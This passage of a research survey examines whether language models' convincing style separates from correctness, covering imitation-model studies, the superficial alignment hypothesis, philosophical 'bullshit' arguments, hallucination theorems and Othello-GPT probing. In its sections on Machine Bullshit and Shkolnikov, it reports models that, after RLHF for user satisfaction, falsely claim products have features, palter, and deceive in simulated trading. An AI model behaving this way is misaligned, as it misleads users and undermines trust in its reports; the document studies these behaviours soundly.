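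| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The larger model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. The 6,000 generated questions are unlikely to have contained many of the test answers, so the training probably helped the model use facts it had learned in pretraining. Some of the gain may come only from answer format, because Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with a reference answer. The narrow examples were a few words long, whereas the broad ones taught the model to chat. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that a conflict between the conversational format and the benchmarks caused the losses. At least some of the differences in this table may therefore reflect style rather than knowledge.

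The second result is that workers preferred copies built on larger base models, and those copies also scored higher on the benchmarks. If the workers had responded only to layout and tone, a better base model would have gained little once its style matched ChatGPT's. They evidently noticed some of the difference in substance, or something that goes with it, such as whether an answer stays on the point. Whether approval tracks accuracy therefore depends on what the developer changes, since it did when the base model improved but not when the same base model was trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations.

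### What a thousand examples can teach

Gudibande's team concludes from this that, in general, a model gets its abilities from pretraining and fine-tuning mostly teaches it to bring them out. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared the same month, contains the best-known statement of that idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that "alignment", the paper's term for the later training that turns the model into an assistant, teaches it which format to use with users.

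If that is right, a few good examples should be enough. Zhou's team used 1,000 examples, totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The team discarded Stack Exchange answers that were very short or very long, or that used the first person.

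LIMA is a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on this set. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants and rated them equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, better answers and more varied questions improved the ratings, while more examples of the same kind did not.

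These numbers impressed people at the time and remain good evidence that style is easy to teach, but they are much weaker evidence of correctness. The main measure was the preference of crowd workers, and the same kind of measure had just failed to reveal the errors in Gudibande's copies. Zhou's team also checked 50 answers themselves. They rated half of them excellent and found that only six failed to meet the request, but the sample was small, and an answer can meet a request and still get facts wrong.

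Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They used LLaMA 2, for which both the pretrained version and the finished chat version are public. In a language model, a last layer, the matrix *W*, turns the final activations, *f*(*x*), into a score for every token that could come next. Chen's team kept *f* from the pretrained model and learned only a correction to the last layer, so that the scores became

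(*W* + Δ*W*) *f*(*x*)

They chose Δ*W* to bring the model's predictions as close as possible to the chat version's. The corrected model processes a question exactly as the pretrained one does and can differ only in which token it selects at the end. They count as superficial whatever part of the chat model's advantage the correction recovers.

It recovered all of the improvement in safety, eliminating the harmful and toxic answers in the tests. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it recovered 78% of the improvement on average, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 58%. The 7-billion-parameter version, for example, went from 3.7% to 14.0% correct on GSM8K, while the chat model reached 23.0%. Training the same model on LIMA's examples raised it only to 5.8%. So a recipe that does well in preference tests can miss most of the possible gain in accuracy.

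One of the paper's examples shows both parts of the result. A shopper buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The pretrained model adds the three prices without multiplying by the quantities and outputs $203. With the corrected last layer, its output opens with "To find the total cost" and gives the correct cost of each item, $204, $160 and $330, but the wrong sum, $894. The chat model's output is similar but has the correct sum, $694.

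A reader in a hurry might well accept the $894, because the layout is right, the steps are visible, and only one digit is wrong. But the step-by-step layout also helped the model calculate. Once the model began writing out the items one by one, it multiplied each price by the right quantity, which it had not done before. For this kind of problem, at least, part of what Chen and colleagues call restyling is a method for getting the answer.

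Their definition has an arbitrary element, since nothing about the last layer makes it the natural home of the superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this objection and offer a definition that doesn't mention style or layers. They ask how much information someone would have to add to a model to make it good at a task. Formally, the complexity of a task *T* at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

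*C*(*T*_δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score of *P* with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or weight changes, all in compressed form. The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks which would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. Without help, the pretrained models in the study got between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems right. For the largest, Olmo3 with 32 billion parameters, a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, roughly a short paragraph of plain text) raised the score to 72.2%. That is too little to teach arithmetic, so the ability must already have been in the model. When the team applied the same methods to a smaller Olmo3 with random weights, the best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6%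 for the pretrained version.

Training after pretraining, which for these models included problems from the same tests, let much shorter programs reach high scores. It also raised the best score, which for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. This fits what critics such as Raghavendra and Lambert point out, that performance keeps rising with more fine-tuning long after the first few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the last part of the improvement may take far more information than the first, which their definition allows. That seems fair, but they decline to specify how short a program or how high a score would count, so it is no longer clear what result would refute the hypothesis.

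The 545-byte addition matters more to the question of style and knowledge than the dispute over the definition does. It was far smaller than LIMA's training set, yet it more than doubled the number of correct answers, although people often summarise the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that fine-tuning changes only style. "Superficial" in this sense means that a change requires only a small addition, and correct answers can require as small an addition as a confident tone if the model already has what it needs to produce them.

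### Too little data to learn facts

A simpler explanation for the imitation results, which Gudibande's team partly accepts, is that the copies saw ChatGPT's style far more often than any particular fact. They trained on perhaps a thousandth as much text as a model sees in pretraining. ChatGPT's style consists of a few habits that recur in almost every answer, so in 100,000 answers a model will see an opening overview and a numbered list tens of thousands of times. It may see the fact that REINFORCE has no critic once, or never. A model that learned style and facts with a single ability would therefore pick up the habits first and miss most of the facts. On this reading, the experiment confirms only what was already accepted, that style is easy to learn and facts are numerous.

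This is a good objection to the claim that style and knowledge are separate faculties inside the network, which training results alone can't establish anyway. The results also don't show what would happen with a much larger set of ChatGPT's answers, and the team expects that enough varied data would close the gap. The objection is weaker against the claim that convincing and correct output are separable in training, because that claim doesn't depend on why imitation raised approval without raising accuracy.

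The amount of data also can't fully explain the results. The 6,000 narrow examples raised accuracy on Natural Questions, while a far larger set of conversations lowered it. A few hundred bytes raised accuracy in mathematics by more than 40 percentage points. In these successes, the base model seems to have already had most of what it needed. LLaMA's pretraining data contained many confident, well-organised explanations, so ChatGPT's manner was easy to bring out. The model had also learned some facts that it did not reliably produce when asked, and narrow training brought those out as well, but the model could not produce facts it had never learned.

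If that is right, the important distinction is between what a model learned in pretraining and what it didn't, and style is usually in the first group because every kind of text has some. The account also predicts that a model that had never seen legal drafting or musical notation should need a great deal of data to imitate it convincingly, even if it follows few rules. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

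These results also show the separation in only one direction, with approval rising while accuracy stays flat. The case for two skills would be stronger if it included correct answers that fail to convince, like those of the doctor in Gorgias's story whom nobody believes. Kirchner's model is one example, because people found its correct solutions hard to check. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which gives a developer more control over what the training rewards than imitation does.

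Imitation may even make a model somewhat less accurate. Suppose ChatGPT can answer a question correctly and the smaller model can't. Training the smaller model to reproduce that answer can't give it the knowledge to answer similar questions, but it does reward the model for replying firmly when it has no basis for an answer. Gudibande and colleagues, following an argument by John Schulman of OpenAI, warn that this teaches a model to guess. They suggest that developers may do better to avoid introducing new knowledge in fine-tuning, even when the copied answers are correct.

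## The view that language models are indifferent to truth

A language model that confidently states a baseless guess is like a student bluffing through a seminar. Some philosophers think this comparison applies to everything a model writes, including its correct answers. In their view, the model produces whatever sounds right, and any truth in the result is a side effect.

### The liar and the bullshitter

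The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this kind of speech its technical name in *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a bestseller when published as a book in 2005. A liar has to keep track of what he takes to be the truth in order to lead his listener away from it, and an honest speaker keeps track of it in order to report it. A bullshitter doesn't keep track of it for either purpose. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints, Frankfurt writes that "his intention is neither to report the truth nor to conceal it". He chooses his words for some other purpose, such as winning votes or seeming well read, and some of what he says may happen to be true.

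The skilled deceiver in Plato's *Phaedrus* is a liar in this sense, because he has to know what each thing really is. Gorgias, competing with a doctor for a medical post, is closer to a bullshitter.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, sets out Frankfurt's account as four conditions, following a summary by the philosopher Andreas Stokke:

- The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true.
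- She is indifferent to what her audience believes.
- She intends to deceive her audience into thinking that she is not bullshitting.
- Nobody can bullshit and lie in the same act.

Fisher's example is a visiting politician who says that the people make this town the wonderful place it is. He doesn't know whether this is true, and he doesn't mind if nobody believes it, as long as they think he is sincere. Bullshit in this strict sense need not be convincing. Most later writers on language models drop the condition that the speaker doesn't mind being disbelieved, often without saying so, because they worry about readers who do believe what they read.

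### The charge against ChatGPT

Commentators were calling ChatGPT a bullshitter within weeks of its release in November 2022, but the wider debate began with "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), an article by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They define bullshit as any utterance made with indifference to its truth. They call it hard if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft otherwise. They introduce the soft kind partly to account for one of Frankfurt's own examples, which seems to involve no such intention. Fania Pascal, ill in hospital, told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She didn't know how such a dog feels, but she was surely not trying to deceive him about that.

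"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they reflect what its developers built it to do, which is to continue text in a human-sounding way. The paper grants that true sentences are often likelier continuations than false ones, since people are right more often than chance. But it replies that good human bullshit also contains some truth, and that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance without caring about truth.

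They acknowledge that a rock has no concern for truth either, but reply that rocks don't produce meaningful sentences that look like assertions, and that nobody designed them to convince anyone.

They are more tentative about hard bullshit, which requires something like an intention. Training selects for text that reads as if a person had written it, and some philosophers of mind trace the goals of animals to selection. If selection can also give a program goals, ChatGPT's goal is to pass for an ordinary conversational partner, which misleads readers about what it is. They reach a similar conclusion using Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They think someone who treats ChatGPT as wanting to tell the truth will predict its behavior badly.

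They also expect the word "hallucination" to affect what engineers try, because it suggests that the model has misperceived something and needs better inputs. They report that connecting ChatGPT to databases, or to the calculation program Wolfram Alpha, had helped only moderately, because, they argue, the model uses whatever it retrieves to sound more convincing. That evidence is about the systems of 2023, and their limits don't follow from their design, since a program that retrieves the right figure and repeats it has given a right answer whatever its purpose.

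In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks and his co-authors restate the most radical part of the claim, that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". The claim concerns how ChatGPT produces text, so even a model that was always right would not refute it.

### What the critics deny

Fisher accepts most of this argument but thinks it must first establish that language models say anything. A speaker can be indifferent to the truth of what she says only if she says something, and philosophers usually hold that this requires intentions. Pebbles that happen to form the word "hi", for example, don't greet anyone. If a language model has no mind, Hicks's argument may therefore imply that it says nothing, and so can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

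She defines "mindless bullshitting" as issuing a proposition in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether it is true or false. The definition doesn't mention minds. Plain next-word generation meets it, as far as anyone knew when she wrote, but generation followed by a check does not. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT described Major falling in at a garden party in the summer of 1992 and climbing out smiling. In November it replied to the same prompt that it knew of no such incident. She at first took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun to check its output, though other users were still getting false stories from similar prompts.

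Fisher denies that language models *have to* bullshit. A model could avoid it by comparing its draft with reference texts, or by passing a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram Alpha. Even a poor check would be enough. A model that consulted an unreliable website and repeated its mistakes would no longer be bullshitting, just as a person who trusts a bad newspaper is mistaken but not a bullshitter. Her notion is therefore a poor guide to correctness, but it means that each model has to be judged separately. It also leaves open whether a network could assess a claim internally while it generates text. Researchers who look for truth directions in a network's activations are investigating something close to that.

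Other critics object to the vocabulary. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, and that none of these mental metaphors helps explain why a chatbot gets a fact wrong. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when calling bullshit on an AI program is a good idea and when it might not be. He argues that doing it properly requires understanding how language models work and what they produce, as well as being able to recognise bullshit.

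Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds that Fisher, Tigard, and a further reply by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan answer Hicks's argument on its own terms only partly or not at all. That criticism seems fair in Fisher's case, since she changes the definition before answering. Hicks and his co-authors infer what ChatGPT is doing from its function, so Routledge's own rebuttal distinguishes several philosophical accounts of what it means for a thing to have a function, drawing on Larry Wright and on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas.

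Wright holds, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A heart is there because it pumps blood, not because it thumps. Applied to a trained network, this account counts against Hicks's view. Some of the weights lead the model to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They are there because they improved its predictions, which they did because most writers get the capital of France right. Houkes and Vermaas tie an artefact's function to people's plans for using it. Hicks and his co-authors note that developers offer chatbots for search and medical advice. Plans for such uses require accuracy.

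In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, written for university teachers, Routledge (2025) also denies that indifference to truth is enough to make a speaker a bullshitter. An actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether her lines are true, but she isn't bullshitting, because she has no ulterior motive that threatens the truth. Routledge argues that a chatbot has no such motive either. He then denies that the model is indifferent to truth, comparing it to a compass. The needle follows only the Earth's magnetic field, but people use it to find geographic north because magnetic and geographic north roughly coincide. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence.

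The compass comparison shows two meanings of "indifferent". A system may have no attitude to the truth, or its output may not depend on the truth. Hicks and his co-authors argue that language models have no such attitude, and a compass has none either. Whether convincing and correct outputs are separable is a question about the second meaning, and researchers can measure how far output depends on the truth. The comparison also suggests that a model should mislead on subjects where the text disagrees with the facts or where there is hardly any text, as a compass does near the magnetic pole.

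### What the training objective rewards

Pretraining rewards a network for learning facts that people write down, though it doesn't reward truth as such. Suppose 10 of the 200 tokens in a biography depend on facts about the person, such as a birthplace or an employer. Suppose also that a network that hasn't learned these facts can at best spread its probability evenly over 1,000 candidates for each of those tokens. Its loss on each is then ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and equals about 1.44 bits.) Assume the loss is 1 nat on each of the other 190 tokens, which carry the grammar and style of a biography.

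| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that depend on facts | 10 | 6.9 nats | 69 nats |
| All other tokens | 190 | 1 nat | 190 nats |

Not knowing the facts accounts for 69 of the 259 nats of loss, or about a quarter, although the factual tokens are only a twentieth of the text. This is a far stronger incentive to learn facts than in the detective novel, where naming the criminal saved a couple of bits in 100,000 tokens. The numbers in this example are made up, and a real network would do better than a blind guess. If it learned that a Polish composer was probably born in Poland, and cut the candidates from 1,000 to 50, its loss on the ten factual tokens would fall to 39 nats, even if it knew nothing about this particular composer. To remove the remaining 39 nats, it would have to learn facts about the individual.

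Training, however, pushes a network to predict what texts state, whether or not it is true. Suppose 70% of the texts about someone give a popular but wrong birthplace and 30% give the right one, with nothing in the wording to show which is coming. The network minimises its loss by giving the wrong town a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3, for an average loss of 0.61 nats. If it gave the right town 99% and the wrong one 1%, its average loss would be 3.2 nats, about five times as high, and training would quickly move it towards the wrong answer.

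More context changes the incentive again. If scholarly biographies usually give the right town and fan pages usually give the wrong one, the best predictor has to store both answers and give whichever fits the text it is continuing.

The phrase "indifferent by design" accurately describes the pretraining objective. If every text in the training data called Lyon the capital of France, pretraining would reward "Lyon" just as much as it now rewards "Paris". The phrase describes the resulting model poorly, because the model's outputs depend on the facts wherever the training texts do. It also applies only to pretraining, since a verifiable reward, such as a check against a known answer, depends on correctness.

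### Why a good predictor still states falsehoods

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that good prediction itself leads a language model to make some false statements. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that no one could work out from a general rule.

Suppose training data contains 10,000 true statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. The share of statements whose fact appears only once, 20% in this case, is a good estimate of the chance that the next true statement will contain a new fact. If about a fifth of the statements were still new near the end of the data, about a fifth of the next ones will be new too. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate, and biologists use it to judge how many species they have yet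 to find.

A calibrated model gives each kind of statement about the probability with which it really occurs, so it has to put about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has never seen. But it can't tell which of them are true. For each unfamiliar person there is one true birthday and 364 false ones, all equally plausible. Nearly all of that 20% therefore falls on false statements, and when the model generates birthdays freely, about one in five will be wrong. In general, with high probability,

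*H* ≥ *M* − *κ* − *ε*

where *H* is the rate of false statements, *M* is the share of facts seen exactly once, *κ* measures how badly calibrated the model is, and *ε* is small if the training set is large and false candidates greatly outnumber true ones.

A model could avoid these errors by repeating only birthdays it had seen, but it would then predict badly, because it would give no probability to the 20% of true statements that are new. The theorem assumes error-free training data, so mistakes in the sources don't explain the result. The model in the example represents its ignorance accurately by giving every date the same small probability. The falsehood appears when a program draws one of these dates at random and prints it as a plain statement.

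This weakens one argument for indifference. A system that had learned everything the data could teach it would still be expected to produce plausible falsehoods about obscure people, so those falsehoods don't show that truth plays no part. But Kalai and Vempala say that the theorem gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. Invented references are among the main examples that Hicks and his co-authors use. They cite a chatbot that supplied five papers that didn't exist, and a lawyer whose brief, written with ChatGPT, was full of made-up cases.

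A later paper by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech traces part of the remaining problem to training and evaluation methods that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a positive expected score. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only above 50% confidence. The Bachelor's *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), which introduces that paper to students, objects that "hallucinate" suggests a process that usually works and occasionally malfunctions. Hicks makes the same objection, and the theorem supports it, since the false birthdays come from the same process as the true ones.

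### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a number. They compare a model's explicit claims with its internal belief. For each statement, *y* is 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if it claims it is false, and *p*, between 0 and 1, is the probability the model gives to its being true. The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|, with *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(*q*(1 − *q*))

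Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity *r* is an ordinary correlation when one variable has only two values. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and one near 1 means the two are unrelated.

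Suppose a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 in four statements. The index then depends on which of them it affirms:

| Claims about the four statements | *r* | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| True, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |

The consistent liar in the second row gets the same index as the honest speaker in the first, as Frankfurt would want, because both are guided by what they believe. They differ only in the sign of *r*. However, the index is undefined for a salesman who affirms everything, because he has no μ₀, even though he is perhaps the purest case of indifference.

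The index also assumes that something in the model represents what is true, even if inaccurately. Hicks's argument does not need this assumption and, read strictly, rules it out. If *p* did not measure a belief, a claim that departed from it would not be evidence of indifference to truth. Liang and colleagues accept this, and treat language models as agents with "effective" beliefs and intentions. They distinguish an honest mistake, in which the claim follows a wrong belief, from bullshit, in which the claim ignores the belief. A model whose claims followed its beliefs could therefore have an index of 0 and still be wrong about everything.

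The index takes a model's belief to be the probability of the first token of its answer to a multiple-choice question. This probability is another output of the same network, in a format that leaves less room for persuasion, so strictly the index measures whether the model's answers agree across two formats. A noisy measure of belief would weaken the correlation and raise the index even if the model were not indifferent to truth.

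### What training for satisfaction did to a shop assistant

Their main experiment used Marketplace, a dataset of 1,200 scenarios in a virtual shop. A user asks about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G, and can see only the price. The assistant has a table of the product's features. Liang's team took the cheapest of three products and made three versions of each scenario, in which the table listed the feature the user wanted, listed it as missing, or left the entry open. They compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, small models from 2023 and 2024, with versions that had gone through RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, the claims shifted as follows:

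| Information in the assistant's table | Claimed the feature was present: before RLHF | After RLHF | Claimed it was absent: before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

In the remaining cases, the assistant said it was uncertain. The link between the table and the claims weakened, with Cramér's V falling from 0.575 to 0.269 (0 means two variables are unrelated, and 1 means one fixes the other). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it became confused about it, because its multiple-choice answers did not deteriorate in the same way. Positive claims increased most where those answers gave the feature a low probability.

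They also conclude that RLHF amplifies deception more when the truth is unknown, which holds for the odds of a false positive claim but not for the rate. The odds rose about 21-fold in the unknown cases and 16-fold in the negative ones, while the rate rose fourfold and nearly sixfold, respectively.

The "before" columns are evidence against the claim that language models are inherently indifferent to truth. The model's answers depended strongly on the table's contents until a particular kind of training weakened that dependence. "Truth" here means information in the prompt, and keeping to a table is easier than being right about the world. Even so, a system that produced convincing text regardless of fact would not be expected to answer differently when the table changed.

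### Four forms of bullshit

Liang's team also counted four kinds of text, adapting a taxonomy of human bullshit by Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West:

| Form | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language that adds no substance | A red car combines style, charm and adventure |
| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | A fund has shown strong returns, with no mention of its high risk |
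| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid commitment | Studies suggest a product may help in some cases |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | A drone service brings significant cuts in delivery time |

For this they built BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which 100 AI assistants recommend products or give expert guidance, sometimes with information that the user lacks. They also used a dataset on political neutrality, with statements from the UN's declaration of human rights, several thousand prompts on political opinions, and 17 American conspiracy theories. The language model o3-mini did the labelling.

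RLHF made these forms more common, and it made paltering both more frequent and more harmful. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, increased empty rhetoric and paltering. Telling the assistant that it served a principal whose interests might differ from the user's increased all four forms. Weasel words were the most common form in political answers. The models compared, such as Llama-2-7b, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 to early 2025.

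These counts are weaker evidence than the shop experiment, where false statements can be identified from the table. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, people hardly agreed on what was bullshit. Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. The language model's labels matched the majority of people in 70% to 90% of cases, and in all cases where at least 80% of people agreed.

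Paltering also fits Frankfurt's concept badly. To mislead someone with only true statements, a speaker has to know, as a liar does, which statements are true, and also what they leave out. If writing out its reasoning makes a model palter more, the model may be making more use of the truth even as it reports less of it. Any test that grades sentences one by one will miss paltering, because every sentence passes even though the reader comes away with a false belief.

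Anthropic's researchers use "bullshitting" more narrowly, for a kind of written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Telling error, indifference and lying apart

A false answer reads the same whatever process produced it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a machine that flips two coins. One coin determines whether it prints "I will trade on insider information" or "I will not", and the other determines whether it adds that it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade on insider information and will not admit it, but no part of the machine selects this output for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for an output that misrepresents the information the system has, with an intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective.

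His framework follows the steps by which a language model produces a token. The text so far determines the network's state, the state determines a score for every possible next token, and a separate procedure selects a token, often with some randomness. A false answer can enter at any of these steps. If the scores favoured a true answer but the random selection produced a false one, the model did not prefer the false answer. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of inferring a preference from such an output "selection misattribution".

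Even if the scores favour the falsehood, it matters whether they do so because the falsehood is advantageous. He compares two false reports by a simulated trader. Denying an insider trade that took place protects the trader's gains, while confessing to one that never happened has no such benefit. A model that makes both errors equally often is just unreliable, but one that mainly makes the profitable error gives some evidence of deceit. The evidence is stronger if the model's preference for that error changes with how much it could gain by hiding the truth from the recipient.

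Together with Frankfurt's distinction, this suggests that a researcher can intervene by changing either the information available to the model or what the reader already knows.

| Source of the false claim | When the model gets different information | When the reader can already see the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The claim follows the new information | The claim stays the same |
| Unlucky draw | The likeliest answer was correct all along | The claim stays the same |
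| Indifference | The claim stays the same | The claim may become vaguer, but no more accurate |
| Lying | The claim changes wherever a different falsehood now pays | The false claim becomes less likely |

The shop experiment used the first intervention. Before RLHF, changing the table from "absent" to "present" raised the share of positive claims by 76 percentage points. After RLHF, the same change raised it by only 30 points. By this test, RLHF made the model much more indifferent to truth, but not completely indifferent.

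It is unclear whether some of the false claims were lies. After RLHF, the model said that missing features were present in 67.9% of cases and that present features were missing in only 1.2%, so its errors mostly favored what customers want to hear. A model that lied would produce this pattern, but so would one that had simply learned to say yes. Letting the customer see the table would help to distinguish the two, because a model that had learned to say yes should keep doing so, while one that preferred to mislead should stop.

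Shkolnikov ran experiments of this type with guessing games and stock trading, on two families of open models. In some experiments, behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism it suggested. In others, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model preferred the misleading answer. Such a preference depends on the difference between what is true and what the recipient believes, and a system indifferent to truth would not use that difference. In those cases, the models behaved more like Frankfurt's liar than his bullshitter. Shkolnikov adds that this doesn't make the model the author of the deception, since the strategy may come from its training data or from the role in the prompt. For the shop assistant, a reward for satisfied customers is an obvious source.

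### Where the three views part

The three views overlap. A network could have an accurate model of a subject and a separate ability to write like an expert, and its claims could then stop reflecting that model when developers train it for approval. The views still lead to different predictions on four questions that experiments can address.

| Question | Sounding expert requires a world model | Style and knowledge are distinct skills | Models are indifferent to truth |
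|---|---|---|---|
| Does training on prediction give a network a model of what its texts describe? | Yes, wherever it keeps convincing a competent judge | Sometimes, but a convincing manner can come without it | No, or only one that has little influence on its claims |
| What happens to accuracy when training rewards approval? | It rises, if the judges catch most errors | It can stay flat while approval rises | Claims come loose from the information the model has |
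| How does the network represent truth and presentation? | Expert presentation draws on the same representations as knowledge | In different parts, which researchers can alter separately | It represents presentation, and truth either not at all or without much effect on the output |
| What happens as models improve? | The gap between convincing and correct closes | It depends on which skill developers train | Errors become rarer, but those that remain are as convincing as ever |

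## Whether networks trained on prediction acquire a model of the world

A language model's training text describes too much for anyone to write down, so it is hard to check whether the model represents it all correctly. Researchers therefore often train small networks on artificial worlds with a few exact rules, and compare what the networks have learned with those rules.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

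In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs already on the board, some of which may have changed several times.

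Li's team trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network was given no information about the board, such as the fact that square C4 lies next to B4. In new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the team removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and retrained the network, its predictions in such games were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

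The team then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. A small nonlinear probe had an error rate of about 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc's colour changed. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

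Linear probes for black and white discs had failed on Othello-GPT, with error rates above 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The same direction in its activations therefore stands for black on one turn and white on the next. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding one of these directions to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's representation of the board. The predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors when judged by the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change.

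Nanda's team also found that Othello-GPT's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often has the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. It may be using a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in a game. But changing the internal board still changed its late moves, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

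Othello-GPT passed a surface test by predicting legal moves, and a deeper one because altering its internal representation of the board altered its play. This is strong evidence that training on prediction alone can produce a world model. But the conditions were favorable, since the game is a tiny world and the network trained on millions of error-free games. When Li's team trained it on about 110,000 championship games instead, 5% of its top predictions were illegal, and the best probe misread 9% of the squares.

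### Directions through an impossible Manhattan

A world model should do more than allow the board to be read from a network's activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping that ideally preserves the structure of the world (a homomorphism). In Othello, such a mapping should treat two sequences of moves as the same position if and only if they lead to the same board.

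*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns both requirements into tests. It first shows that a legal next move is weak evidence of a world model. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, in which play continues until the frame is full. A program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

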